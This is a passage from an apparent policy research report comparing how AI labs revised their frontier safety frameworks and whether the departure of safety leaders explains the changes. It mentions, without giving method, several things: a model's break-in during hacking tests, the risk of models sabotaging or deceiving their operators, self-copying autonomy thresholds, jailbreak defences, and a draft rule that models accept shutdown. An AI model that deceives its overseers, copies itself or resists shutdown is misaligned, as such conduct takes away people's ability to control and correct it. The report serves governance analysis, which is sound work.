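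Two of the changes that OpenAI made to the framework in April 2025 affected the outcome, and they pulled in opposite directions. The company had made the Critical level for hacking easier to reach, and it was the reworded route that it described when it explained Astra's rating to the public. No practical set of tests could have shown that Astra met the 2023 wording. (There was a second route, through novel attack strategies, in both versions.)

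The release rule had become looser. OpenAI now only had to judge the safeguards sufficient, and it did so in the same post that confirmed the rating. Astra might also have met the fixed ceiling of 2023, because it refused 91.5% of forbidden requests when OpenAI tested ways to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for Sol.

The people who ran safety in April 2025 had left their posts by the time a provision they had overseen slowed a model. This is evidence that a framework can work without its authors there to defend it. OpenAI has not said who made the August decision. If Agarwal was still chairing the Safety Advisory Group when she left, the group had either a new chair or no chair when it considered Astra.

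The decision does not show that the departures were harmless, because it came only weeks after them. The evaluators, the tests and the habit of treating a doubtful case as dangerous were presumably much the same as in June, and the effects of lost knowledge may take longer to show. OpenAI was also under exceptional pressure. A better test would be how it handles a doubtful result a year later, when none of its models has recently been in the news for a break-in.

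### The rewrite

Accounts from 18 August differ on how much OpenAI means to change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and Constantin both wrote that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's own post said that it would "evolve" the document and that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current one. Additions alone would leave the existing promises in place, whereas a full rewrite could change any of them. Both news reports also described most of the framework as dating from 2023, which understates the April 2025 revision.

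Any safety leadership would have had reasons to revise the framework. Astra had reached Critical, the highest level, so the hacking threshold could no longer distinguish it from a much more dangerous successor. Much of the framework is also built around the decision to release a model, but the Hugging Face breach happened before that, during testing. OpenAI said the new version should bring its safeguards together "across training and deployment" and better reflect what future models can do.

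By the time of the announcement, Heidecke and Agarwal had left and Scandinaro had moved, so the earlier leaders are probably not finishing the text. OpenAI has not said when the work began, so they may have helped start it. The company lost more people who knew the old rules in the autumn. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reported that David Robinson, who had led transparency work on the safety team, had resigned. OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers in October.

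OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework by early December 2026. The entries for 7 October to 9 November on its *Safety* news page include an updated Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, but no Preparedness Framework. On 18 November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which explains its safeguards during research, internal use and public release. The new framework is supposed to cover roughly the same stages, so this may be a preview. The three tests for a weakened commitment can't be applied until there is a new text to compare with the old one, so it is not yet known whether the new framework is stronger or weaker.

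The practices OpenAI announced in August would strengthen the framework if the company added them to it. The monitoring rules require more than before and cover training and testing as well as release. The rule that staff should pause an activity they cannot clear within 30 minutes would be a notable addition, since the Safety Advisory Group can only advise. But while these rules appear only in a blog post, the company can drop them without following the framework's amendment procedure.

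A weakening of the framework would be easiest to miss in its thresholds. OpenAI could add a level above Critical for models more capable than Astra. This would be harmless if OpenAI kept the present requirements at Critical, but it would weaken the commitment if OpenAI required safeguards during development only at the new level. Readers would have to compare the requirements at each level, because the names alone could suggest that the framework had become stricter.

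A proposal from OpenAI hints at what the company wants. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary published by the website ai-today.org, chief executive Sam Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. At each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before continuing. The first check would concern how well people can monitor the model, but its threshold is undecided. OpenAI argues that a company can fall behind its rivals if it holds back alone. If the new framework's limits depended on rivals accepting them too, the framework would be easier to waive, much as it is under the 2025 clause on other developers' releases.

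Legal requirements have since led OpenAI to restore a little of what it removed in 2025. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers "harmful manipulation", which overlaps with the persuasion category the company dropped. It also covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, such as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. The promise on manipulation is weak, however. OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory and thinks monitoring after release will often work better than testing before it.

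That document could also make a change to the hacking threshold easier to spot. Its top tier for hacking is worded almost the same as the Critical level in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI has promised to present the board's Safety and Security Committee with any material changes and to publish them, with its justification, within 30 days. If the company raised the threshold in its new Preparedness Framework, it would have to explain a matching change to the other document or leave the two with different definitions.

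## Did Anthropic's policy change when its responsible scaling officer did?

Anthropic is known to have changed its Responsible Scaling Officer once, and has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) eight times. One of those revisions, version 2.0, came out in October 2024, the same month Jared Kaplan took over from Sam McCandlish. But the biggest revision, version 3.0, came out on 24 February 2026, when Kaplan had been in the job for sixteen months. It dropped Anthropic's promise to stop training or releasing models if the company could not make them safe enough.

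| Version | Date | Officer | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | McCandlish | First version | First version |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | McCandlish, then Kaplan | Fewer fixed tests; wider escape clause | New threshold for AI research; more internal criticism |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Kaplan | No duty to define the next level's tests early | New threshold for state weapons programs |
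| 2.2 | May 2025 | Kaplan | Security standard covers fewer insiders | Nothing |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Kaplan | No promise to pause | Risk Reports, safety roadmap, some outside review |
| 3.1 to 3.4 | April to July 2026 | Probably Kaplan | Narrower threshold for AI research | Trust can demand outside review |

The policy does not name the officer. Its changelog mentions no successor to Kaplan, but it does not mention his appointment either. He probably still held the post in December 2026, though Anthropic does not seem to have confirmed this publicly.

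### The version that arrived with Kaplan

The 2023 policy named many of its tests in advance. Under version 2.0, Anthropic instead had to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, partly because the tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Anthropic also dropped a fixed sixfold buffer between the models it tested and the thresholds. A model that could survive and copy itself without human help would no longer trigger stricter safeguards automatically, but would instead trigger more testing and faster preparation.

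Much of this followed from problems Anthropic had already had. When it reviewed its first year under the policy, it found four shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days late, replaced some of the tasks specified for testing autonomy, left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and, in one area, run tests that were not designed to establish the buffer. It judged that none of these had made its models meaningfully less safe. It then relaxed at least two of the rules it had failed to meet, those on the testing interval and the buffer.

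All four shortfalls occurred while McCandlish was the officer. He was presumably still in the post while Anthropic drafted the revision, because the company announced Kaplan's appointment together with the finished text. Kaplan may well have influenced the revision as chief science officer. But the problems that version 2.0 addressed arose before he took over, so his appointment is a poor explanation for the changes.

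The most consequential change in version 2.0, which attracted little attention, made it easier for Anthropic to loosen its own restrictions because of what other developers were doing. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 policy allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a bad actor was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024 it was enough that another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would still have to make a case to the US government for regulation.

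This made the promise to pause much easier to waive, sixteen months before Anthropic removed it. Anthropic left the clause out of its list of the "most notable changes" in version 2.0, and described the revision as keeping the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

### The small revisions of 2025

Until version 3 of its policy, Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter protections at each level. It had promised to define the tests for the next level by the time it built models that needed the current one. Version 2.1 dropped that promise in March 2025 because, Anthropic said, dangerous abilities do not develop in neat groups. Anthropic promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The new promise requires less because it is vaguer about what must be ready and when.

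Version 2.2 of the policy, in May 2025, changed a footnote about ASL-3 security, the standard for protecting a model's weights from theft. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning unusually skilled employees working for a foreign government. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. This weakened the commitment by requiring protection against fewer kinds of insider.

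Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the explanation in its changelog. Anthropic argued that the threat from biological weapons at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a trick for bypassing the safeguards than from theft. It added that few employees could steal a model anyway. This argument about the threat is reasonable, but Anthropic made it in the same month it first put ASL-3 safeguards into effect.

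Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, suggests that feasibility mattered too. Holden Karnofsky, who advises Anthropic on the policy and reports to the Responsible Scaling Officer, recalls that people disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought even technically sophisticated staff with authorized access should be unable to steal the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time the company had. Others had a lower bar in mind, which he thinks Anthropic probably meets even without limits on how fast data can leave its systems, one of the main measures it had worked on for ASL-3. The staff carrying out the published standard therefore disagreed about what it required even though the officer had not changed for months.

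### What version 3 removed and added

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 has no such sentence. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. It does not commit Anthropic to following the industry recommendations on its own.

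The old policy's next security level for model weights corresponded roughly to the research organization RAND's Security Level 4, which would defend against theft by governments. Anthropic now only recommends that level to the industry. It does promise to keep at least its ASL-3 protections for models that could help make chemical or biological weapons. Williams and Freund found that it had not lowered any safeguard already in place.

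They also point out that the default has reversed. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards, which it could relax if competitors did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones and promises stronger ones only if competitors adopt them or it has a clear lead. If it has that lead, it must delay development as necessary until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes the lead is significant.

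The timing of another deletion is harder to defend. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross this threshold, but that ruling out a crossing was becoming "increasingly difficult" and more subjective than the company would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only a higher one, for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress.

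Despite the uncertainty, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, even though it judged that its policy did not require one. The Risk Reports introduced in version 3.0 extend that practice to all its public models and to internal models that pose significantly greater risks.

The other main addition is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic promises to report whether it meets the goals but calls them nonbinding. Version 3.0 also requires an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and its public version omits too much for an outside researcher to properly assess the conclusions.

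The promise to pause and the security requirements became weaker by the three tests, because they require less than before. Anthropic added sabotage by its own models to the dangers the policy covers and, without explanation, removed radiological and nuclear weapons.

The policy no longer has the old escape clause, because it no longer makes a general promise that Anthropic might need to waive. Anthropic does need approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) when its case rests on marginal risk. This procedure is stricter than the old clause, but it protects a much weaker promise.

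### Was Anthropic right to drop the promise?

Anthropic mainly argues that if it stopped while competitors continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that government action has been slow and that the strongest safeguards may be impossible for one company. RAND considers its own highest security level "currently not possible" and thinks reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its own higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but says this would have defeated the purpose of the policy. Kaplan also defended the change publicly.

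Karnofsky is more enthusiastic, calling himself "affirmatively excited" about version 3. He says that a large, voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies, which he thinks are supposed to make a company work hard on safeguards, try out rules that governments might adopt, and build agreement about the risks. He argues that none of this requires an unbreakable promise, because a company will work to avoid the embarrassment of missing its own standard.

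Karnofsky's best example of the policy's effect is Anthropic's defense against jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Engineers had to build filters into the products, customers complained when the filters blocked harmless requests, and other companies that offered the models had to run the same filters. He doubts that all the departments involved would have cooperated without the policy.

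For the higher levels, however, Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the weights from governments in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or doing something nearly as drastic. Anthropic's leadership thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant abilities within two years. Staff could try long shots, or improve security gradually and hope that the abilities didn't arrive by then. The prospect of such drastic measures also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund accept this point, and it is probably the strongest argument for the rewrite, since a threshold is of little use if the people judging it have so much to lose by finding that a model has crossed it.

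But the jailbreak example also supports the other side. Anthropic got its departments to cooperate on a safeguard it needed before release. Missing a roadmap goal does not delay a release, so the company has less reason to finish a difficult one on time. The early results are still encouraging. Anthropic met two goals by April 2026, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed a third on 6 October, almost three months early, by developing an automated method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as its paid outside testers. But the company had set these goals to be achievable, and had "moderate confidence" in the third from the start.

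Williams and Freund think Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and pause, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it openly. They prefer the last, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause. But they object that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may copy the retreat without the added transparency. A Risk Report admitting that a model is too dangerous, published along with the model, would alarm governments less than a pause would.

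They also suggest promises Anthropic could have made alone, such as a minimum number of staff for the roadmap goals, or board approval before it releases models above a certain level of ability. These would have required little of the company, and a rival's behavior would hardly have made them harder to keep. The competition argument explains why Anthropic dropped the pause, but not why it replaced it with so few binding commitments.

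The critics' main complaint is about trust. Many people had understood the old policy as a promise to stop regardless of what others did, and Anthropic did not correct them. Karnofsky concedes that the impression was easy to get and that the company is responsible for it. He objects to treating every revision that makes the policy less binding as dishonorable, and says he would have argued for a far less ambitious first version had he expected that reaction. But people who relied on the first version cannot undo that, and they have good reason to trust a company's next promise less if it says afterwards that its clearest one was a draft.

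### Who was behind the rewrite?

A change of officer cannot explain version 3, because Kaplan had already held the post through two smaller revisions. As a co-founder, he had also been at Anthropic for the whole history of the policy. The officer's job includes proposing changes to the policy, so he had a role in the revision.

Karnofsky led the rewrite, and he knew the aims of the original policy, though he may now remember them in a way that suits his present view. He had helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, and was there when people argued over whether cautious companies should slow down alone. METR's first post on the subject already suggested a clause for companies in that position.

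Karnofsky's arrival fits the dates better than the change of officer does. He began advising Anthropic on the policy around autumn 2024 and joined full-time in January 2025 with the policy as his main task. By his own account, he had been pushing for the change for about a year when version 3 appeared, so he must have started within weeks of joining. A list of departures would miss a policy change caused by someone joining. But his influence depended on persuading the board, the chief executive and Kaplan, and Anthropic had already shown in 2024 that it was prepared to loosen the promise.

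Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned shortly before version 3 came out. His resignation cannot have prompted the rewrite, because Karnofsky had already been pursuing it for a year. The rewrite might have contributed to his decision to leave, but the timing does not show that it did.

### How the looser policy worked in 2026

Anthropic had revised version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy four times by July 2026. In April it stated explicitly that it could pause development even where the policy did not require it, and gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In May it changed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons.

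Anthropic had the most trouble with the threshold for automated AI research. Under the policy, the threshold is crossed if AI can replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and AI's own contribution is probably the cause. Anthropic reworded the second condition in April and again in July, when it clarified that the condition is not met if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors keep overall progress steady. By the wording test, this slightly weakens the policy. Anthropic argues that the threshold is meant to detect runaway self-improvement, which there is little reason to expect if progress is steady.

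METR examined this part of the August Risk Report with access to a private version and other unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact the review, and METR could disclose whether it had. An informed outsider thus publicly disagreed with the company about a threshold, which is roughly what supporters of version 3 had hoped for.

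The Risk Reports have also disclosed bad news. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 even though its *System Card* (2026) for the models, published on 1 September, rates the risk of catastrophe from misaligned behavior as "low rather than very low". The *System Card* refers to the August report's explanation that incidents during hacking tests had made the company less certain.

On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had crossed the threshold for automated research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found the statement in a prospectus for the company's share offering. Anthropic based this conclusion on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold.

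Both statements can be true, but together they leave it unclear what the policy now requires. Anthropic must arrange an outside review of reports on a model that has crossed the threshold, but it could argue that no such model exists yet. It must delay if it will soon have such a model and its competitors clearly will not, which is hard to show when they are so close behind.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected a general halt to AI development but argued for a slower pace. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first major stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights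 and the quality of its alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

News reports differ on what the company paused. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in the general release of new advanced models, whereas *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) described a delay in training. The quoted passage supports Lotz. A delay in pretraining will probably postpone the next model's release, but it does not prevent the release of a finished model, and Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 three weeks earlier.

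The delay is good evidence for Karnofsky's claim that a company can slow down without having promised to. Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. One day's trading is weak evidence of how a long pause would affect the company commercially, but it suggests that a short one need not be ruinous.

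The old policy would probably have required much more. The threshold Anthropic says it has crossed comes from the highest research threshold in version 2.2, which people generally understood to require protection from government hackers. If Anthropic could not provide that protection, it would have had to stop until it could, or invoke the escape clause. Given how close its rivals were, it might well have invoked the clause. In that case, the two policies may have differed less in practice than in wording, although under the old one Anthropic would have had to explain publicly why it was going ahead.

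Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called this wholly inadequate. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomed Amodei's essay as a step in the right direction, but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China.

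Anthropic had dropped its promise because it did not expect rivals to slow down too. Yet hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI wrote that it had taken a similar step with its next flagship model (Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*). Amodei hopes to formalize Anthropic's new measures over time, but neither they nor OpenAI's new monitoring rules are part of a safety framework yet.

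## Do other developers revise their frameworks without losing safety leaders?

Google DeepMind revised its framework without losing safety leaders, at least until the summer of 2026. It published four versions in two years, mostly making the framework stricter, and two of the three people who signed the announcement of the first version also signed the announcement of the third. Meta, xAI and Microsoft have revised their frameworks too, but they tell the public so little about who runs the frameworks that an outsider could easily miss a departure.

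| Developer | Framework versions | People publicly linked to it |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | May 2024, February 2025, September 2025, April 2026 | Anca Dragan, Helen King, Allan Dafoe, Four Flynn and others |
| Meta | February 2025, July 2025, April 2026 | Apparently none |
| xAI | Two drafts in February 2025; August 2025, December 2025, June 2026 | Apparently none |
| Microsoft | February 2025, February 2026 | Natasha Crampton, through her office |

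### Google DeepMind's four versions

In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) credited a Frontier Safety Team with coordinating the first version and made it responsible for refining the document later. Dragan directs AI safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind. The framework's main thresholds, Critical Capability Levels, mark the point at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

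Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) lists five people who developed the second version and nine who led the work. The nine included all three signatories of the first announcement and Demis Hassabis, then the chief executive. Flynn, King and Dragan signed the announcement of version 3.0 that September. Dafoe did not, but that is not evidence that he had left or changed jobs.

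The table shows the main changes, judged by the three tests for a weakened commitment.

| Provision | What changed | Weaker? |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a model past a misuse threshold | Since 2.0, a governance body must first approve a safety case | No, stricter |
| Manipulation | Added in 3.0 | No, stricter |
| Large-scale internal use of models that speed up AI research | Safety case required since 3.0 | No, stricter |
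| Security of models past a misuse threshold | Higher recommended level in 3.1 | No, but still a recommendation |
| Autonomy | Had its own threshold in 1.0, has none in 3.1 | Yes |
| Ability to undermine human control | "Critical" level in 2.0, "tracked" level in 3.1 | Partly |

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Requiring one made Google's framework stricter, because the company can't make a model that has crossed a misuse threshold generally available until somebody has approved the argument. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced the manipulation threshold five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework. The two companies looked at much the same research and moved in opposite directions, although Google still calls its threshold exploratory.

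Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) now recommends, but does not require, "Security Level 2+" for models past a misuse threshold. This level adds protection against insiders and well-funded criminal groups to the second of RAND's security levels, for example through background checks and round-the-clock threat hunting. A post by a member of GovAI, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the change but overstates it by describing the company as committing to the higher standard. Google can accept a lower level if it matches the security that others apply to similar models, or if Google decides that the benefits of publishing the model's weights outweigh the risks. Google does not have to announce that it has done so, whereas OpenAI must announce an adjustment under its clause on rivals' releases.

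The clearest loss from Google DeepMind's framework is its autonomy threshold. The first version (Google DeepMind, 2024) had a threshold for a model that could acquire resources by itself and use them to run more copies of itself. Version 3.1 no longer includes it. Other headings, such as the automation of AI research, now cover some of the danger, but a model could presumably learn to rent servers and copy itself without being able to replace a research team.

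The change to the provision on human control is harder to judge. The second version had "critical" levels for reasoning that would let a model deceive its operators. Version 3.1 covers this with a Tracked Capability Level, a new and lower kind of threshold for harm that is significant but not severe. A model at this level needs a risk assessment and approval before release or risky internal use, but not a safety case. But the old approach was exploratory and consisted largely of research on automated monitoring, so Google may now be promising more despite the lower threshold. The GovAI post says this level is arguably the most important of the new ones, but that its definition is vague and Google does not specify which tests would show that a model had reached it.

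Version 3.1 also adds a three-sentence section on governance, in which Google calls responsibilities "clearly defined" but does not define them. As the GovAI post points out, a reader can't learn who could block a release or what happens when teams disagree. Google named fourteen people behind the second version and had three sign the announcement of the third, but it announced version 3.1 only by adding a note to the September 2025 post. So the evidence that the safety leads stayed in place is good up to September 2025 and weak after that, though there seem to be no reports that Dragan, King or Flynn left.

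### The reorganization of August 2026

Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August 2026, four months after version 3.1. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had already been more formally involved in recent model releases than Hassabis, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). This makes it less likely that release decisions changed abruptly. But three engineers told Fortune that the lab was not getting a new chief executive and was losing some of its independence from Google (*How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling*, 2026). Version 3.1 had already made a small change in that direction by referring to "Google" where earlier versions referred to "Google DeepMind".

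A second change affects the framework more directly. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google was moving a responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind in early September and into global affairs, closer to the company's lobbying and public policy work. Some employees worried that the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks in new models. The team tests models for nuclear, biological and chemical dangers, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The framework depends on these tests, among others.

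Two years earlier, in April 2024, Google had argued for the opposite arrangement when it moved its Responsible AI teams from Google Research into DeepMind. Google's *Building for our AI future* said the move would bring them "closer to where the models are built and scaled". Global affairs had also housed an earlier internal watchdog, the Responsible Innovation team. OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reports that the team lost its leader and was restructured at the start of 2024.

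The move frees the evaluators from managers with launch dates to meet. But global affairs deals with governments, so it has its own reason to care how a risk will look to them.

Google does not appear to have revised the framework since. It has promised to review the framework at least once a year, so a review is due by April 2027. That review will be the first with the responsibility team outside DeepMind, and it will be a much better test of whether the reorganization matters than anything published so far.

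### Meta

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025. It published a minor revision, version 1.1, on 14 July, a date recorded in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025). The framework covered hacking and chemical and biological weapons. In it, Meta promised to stop developing a model that posed a "critical" risk, and not to release one at the next level down, until safeguards had lowered the risk.

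That promise sounds stricter than most rivals', but Meta classed a model as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a competitor had already released an equally dangerous model, Meta could argue that its own was not unique. OpenAI and Google put their allowances for rivals' models in their rules about safeguards, while Meta put its allowance in the threshold, where a reader looking for a waiver is less likely to find it.

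In April 2026 Meta replaced this document with version 2, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Meta's announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), calls the new version "more rigorous" and also introduces a safety report for the company's Muse Spark model. The new framework adds loss of control to the two older areas, so it is stronger by the second test because it covers more cases.

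Meta also rose from sixth to fourth place in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), but the rise may not reflect changes to its framework. The index grades companies in six areas, and the framework is only part of what it covers. A company can also move up because another moves down.

Meta's AI leadership changed a great deal between the first and third versions of its framework. In summer 2025 the company put its AI work into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang, whom it had hired from the data company Scale AI. Yann LeCun, its longtime chief AI scientist, announced in November that he was leaving to start a company.

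Both men were research leaders, and neither seems to have had formal responsibility for the framework, so this is not a clear case of heavy turnover in safety leadership followed by a stronger framework. LeCun had long dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe, so his departure may even have made it easier for Meta to adopt a framework covering loss of control. The relevant turnover would be among the people who assess the risks and approve the releases, and Meta does not appear to have named them publicly.

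### xAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, started from a very weak position. In its first draft, dated 10 February 2025, xAI (2025) said that it expected the policy to apply only to future models "not currently in development", which exempted every model it had. It promised an update within three months. A second draft ten days later repeated both the exemption and the promise.

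The final version came out on 20 August, about three months late. xAI dropped the exemption and applied the policy to models such as Grok, its chatbot. It also set numerical limits, including one that allowed a release if the model lied less than half the time on MASK, a test that pressures models to say things they do not believe. That limit is easy to check, but it would permit a very dishonest model.

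xAI renamed and reissued the document on 31 December 2025, and again revised it on 30 June 2026. In the June version, xAI promises a full risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year and says that it "may" run smaller evaluations in between. Google, by comparison, assesses each new frontier model before its first release outside the company, apart from low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. For a developer that releases several models a year, an annual assessment could leave some of them with much lighter testing.

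Parts of the June text closely resemble Google's. Both companies write that they may change their approach as they gain experience and insights on "the projected capabilities of future frontier models", and both describe assessing "various checkpoints or versions of a model" before and after deployment. Borrowing good rules is sensible, and the wording may come from a common template, but a company that borrows them can improve its framework on paper without anyone there working out why the provisions exist. Comparing versions of the framework would then reveal little about what the staff know.

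The departures at xAI are hard to connect to the company's December framework. CNN reported in January 2026 that three members of xAI's small safety team, including the head of product safety, had left in the preceding weeks. The framework is dated the day before California's law on frontier AI took effect, and the law explains that date better than the departures do. It is not publicly known whether any of the three had worked on the framework.

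By the summer xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh in the Future of Life Institute's index, with a failing grade. The grade covers much more than the framework, and the known changes to the framework's text between February and August 2025 mostly made it stricter, so the fall does not make xAI a case of turnover with weakening. The three tests would not detect a company that kept its rules but got worse at following them.

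### Microsoft

Microsoft's best-known cut to its safety staff came before it had a framework to weaken. In March 2023 it laid off its ethics and society team, which had helped product designers put the company's principles for responsible AI into practice. The Office of Responsible AI, which sets the company's rules, continued under Natasha Crampton, the chief responsible AI officer. She also held that post when Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) came out nearly two years later. (OpenAI gave its 2026 compliance document the same title.)

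Microsoft went from having no framework to having one, which can't count as weakening. The layoff might have made the framework worse than it would otherwise have been, but nobody can check this because there is no other version to compare it with.

The first version of Microsoft's framework covered offensive hacking, weapons of mass destruction and "advanced autonomy", a danger for which Google later dropped its separate threshold. Microsoft also said, in a submission published through the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, that it would pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce. Anthropic dropped a similar promise in February 2026. The promise was probably easier for Microsoft to make, because at the time it sold mainly OpenAI's most advanced models and had less to lose by pausing its own.

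Microsoft revised its framework in February 2026 and wrote that it expected to revise it "significantly over time". Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) says that the company rebuilt its general standard for responsible AI and carried out more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses in the year to June 2026. The number of reviews indicates that someone is doing the work, but it does not show how often a review stopped or changed a product.

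In September Microsoft also published a draft code of conduct for its own models. THE Journal, a technology magazine, reported that the draft requires models to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. These requirements are demanding, but they apply to the models' behavior, while a safety framework restricts the company. Even if a model followed the code perfectly, Microsoft could still release it with inadequate safeguards. The company was not yet using the draft in training, and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

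### Sorting the cases

Google DeepMind appears in more than one group because its revisions were mixed.

| Group | Cases |
|---|---|
| Turnover with weakening | None established among these four |
| Turnover without weakening | Google after August 2026, so far |
| Weakening without turnover | Google DeepMind's autonomy threshold and, less clearly, its level for undermining human control |
| Neither | Most of Google DeepMind's changes from 2.0 to 3.1 |
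| Too little information | Meta, xAI, Microsoft |

The second row includes "so far" because Google has had only a few months to change anything. Meta does not belong in that row, because a change of research leadership should not count as turnover in safety leadership. Microsoft's framework assigns decisions to executives by role, so a change of person could go unnoticed. The stated aims of its 2026 revision also do not establish whether particular duties became looser. Existing scorecards do not fill these gaps. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for example, grades companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Such a grade measures how strong a framework is at one moment, not whether it became stronger or weaker or who was in charge when it changed.

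The most useful item in the table is the autonomy threshold, which covers models that could survive or copy themselves without human help. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all once had one, and all three later removed it or reduced what it triggered. OpenAI did so after its first head of Preparedness had moved to other work, Anthropic in the month it changed its Responsible Scaling Officer, and Google while its known safety leads apparently remained in place. Because the three companies had such different staffing histories, a common cause is more plausible than a separate personnel explanation for each. They may all have decided that self-copying matters less than other dangers, or that it was too hard to test for. They may also have copied one another, or noticed that their models were getting close to the threshold.

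However, Google is only one company, and the only one of the four with enough named people to check for departures. OpenAI's safety leaders were well known, and reporters followed their exits closely. But if the person who runs xAI's framework resigned, the public might never find out, and the company would still look stable.

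## How have the boards and committees above the frameworks changed?

Since 2023, the committee that oversees safety at OpenAI has become more independent of the chief executive and has gained clearer powers. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) now has the right to elect most of the company's directors, but it has lost four of its five original trustees, including the only one who worked on AI safety research. Neither body is publicly known to have refused or delayed a revision of a safety framework, but a refusal would probably not become public.

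### What each body can do

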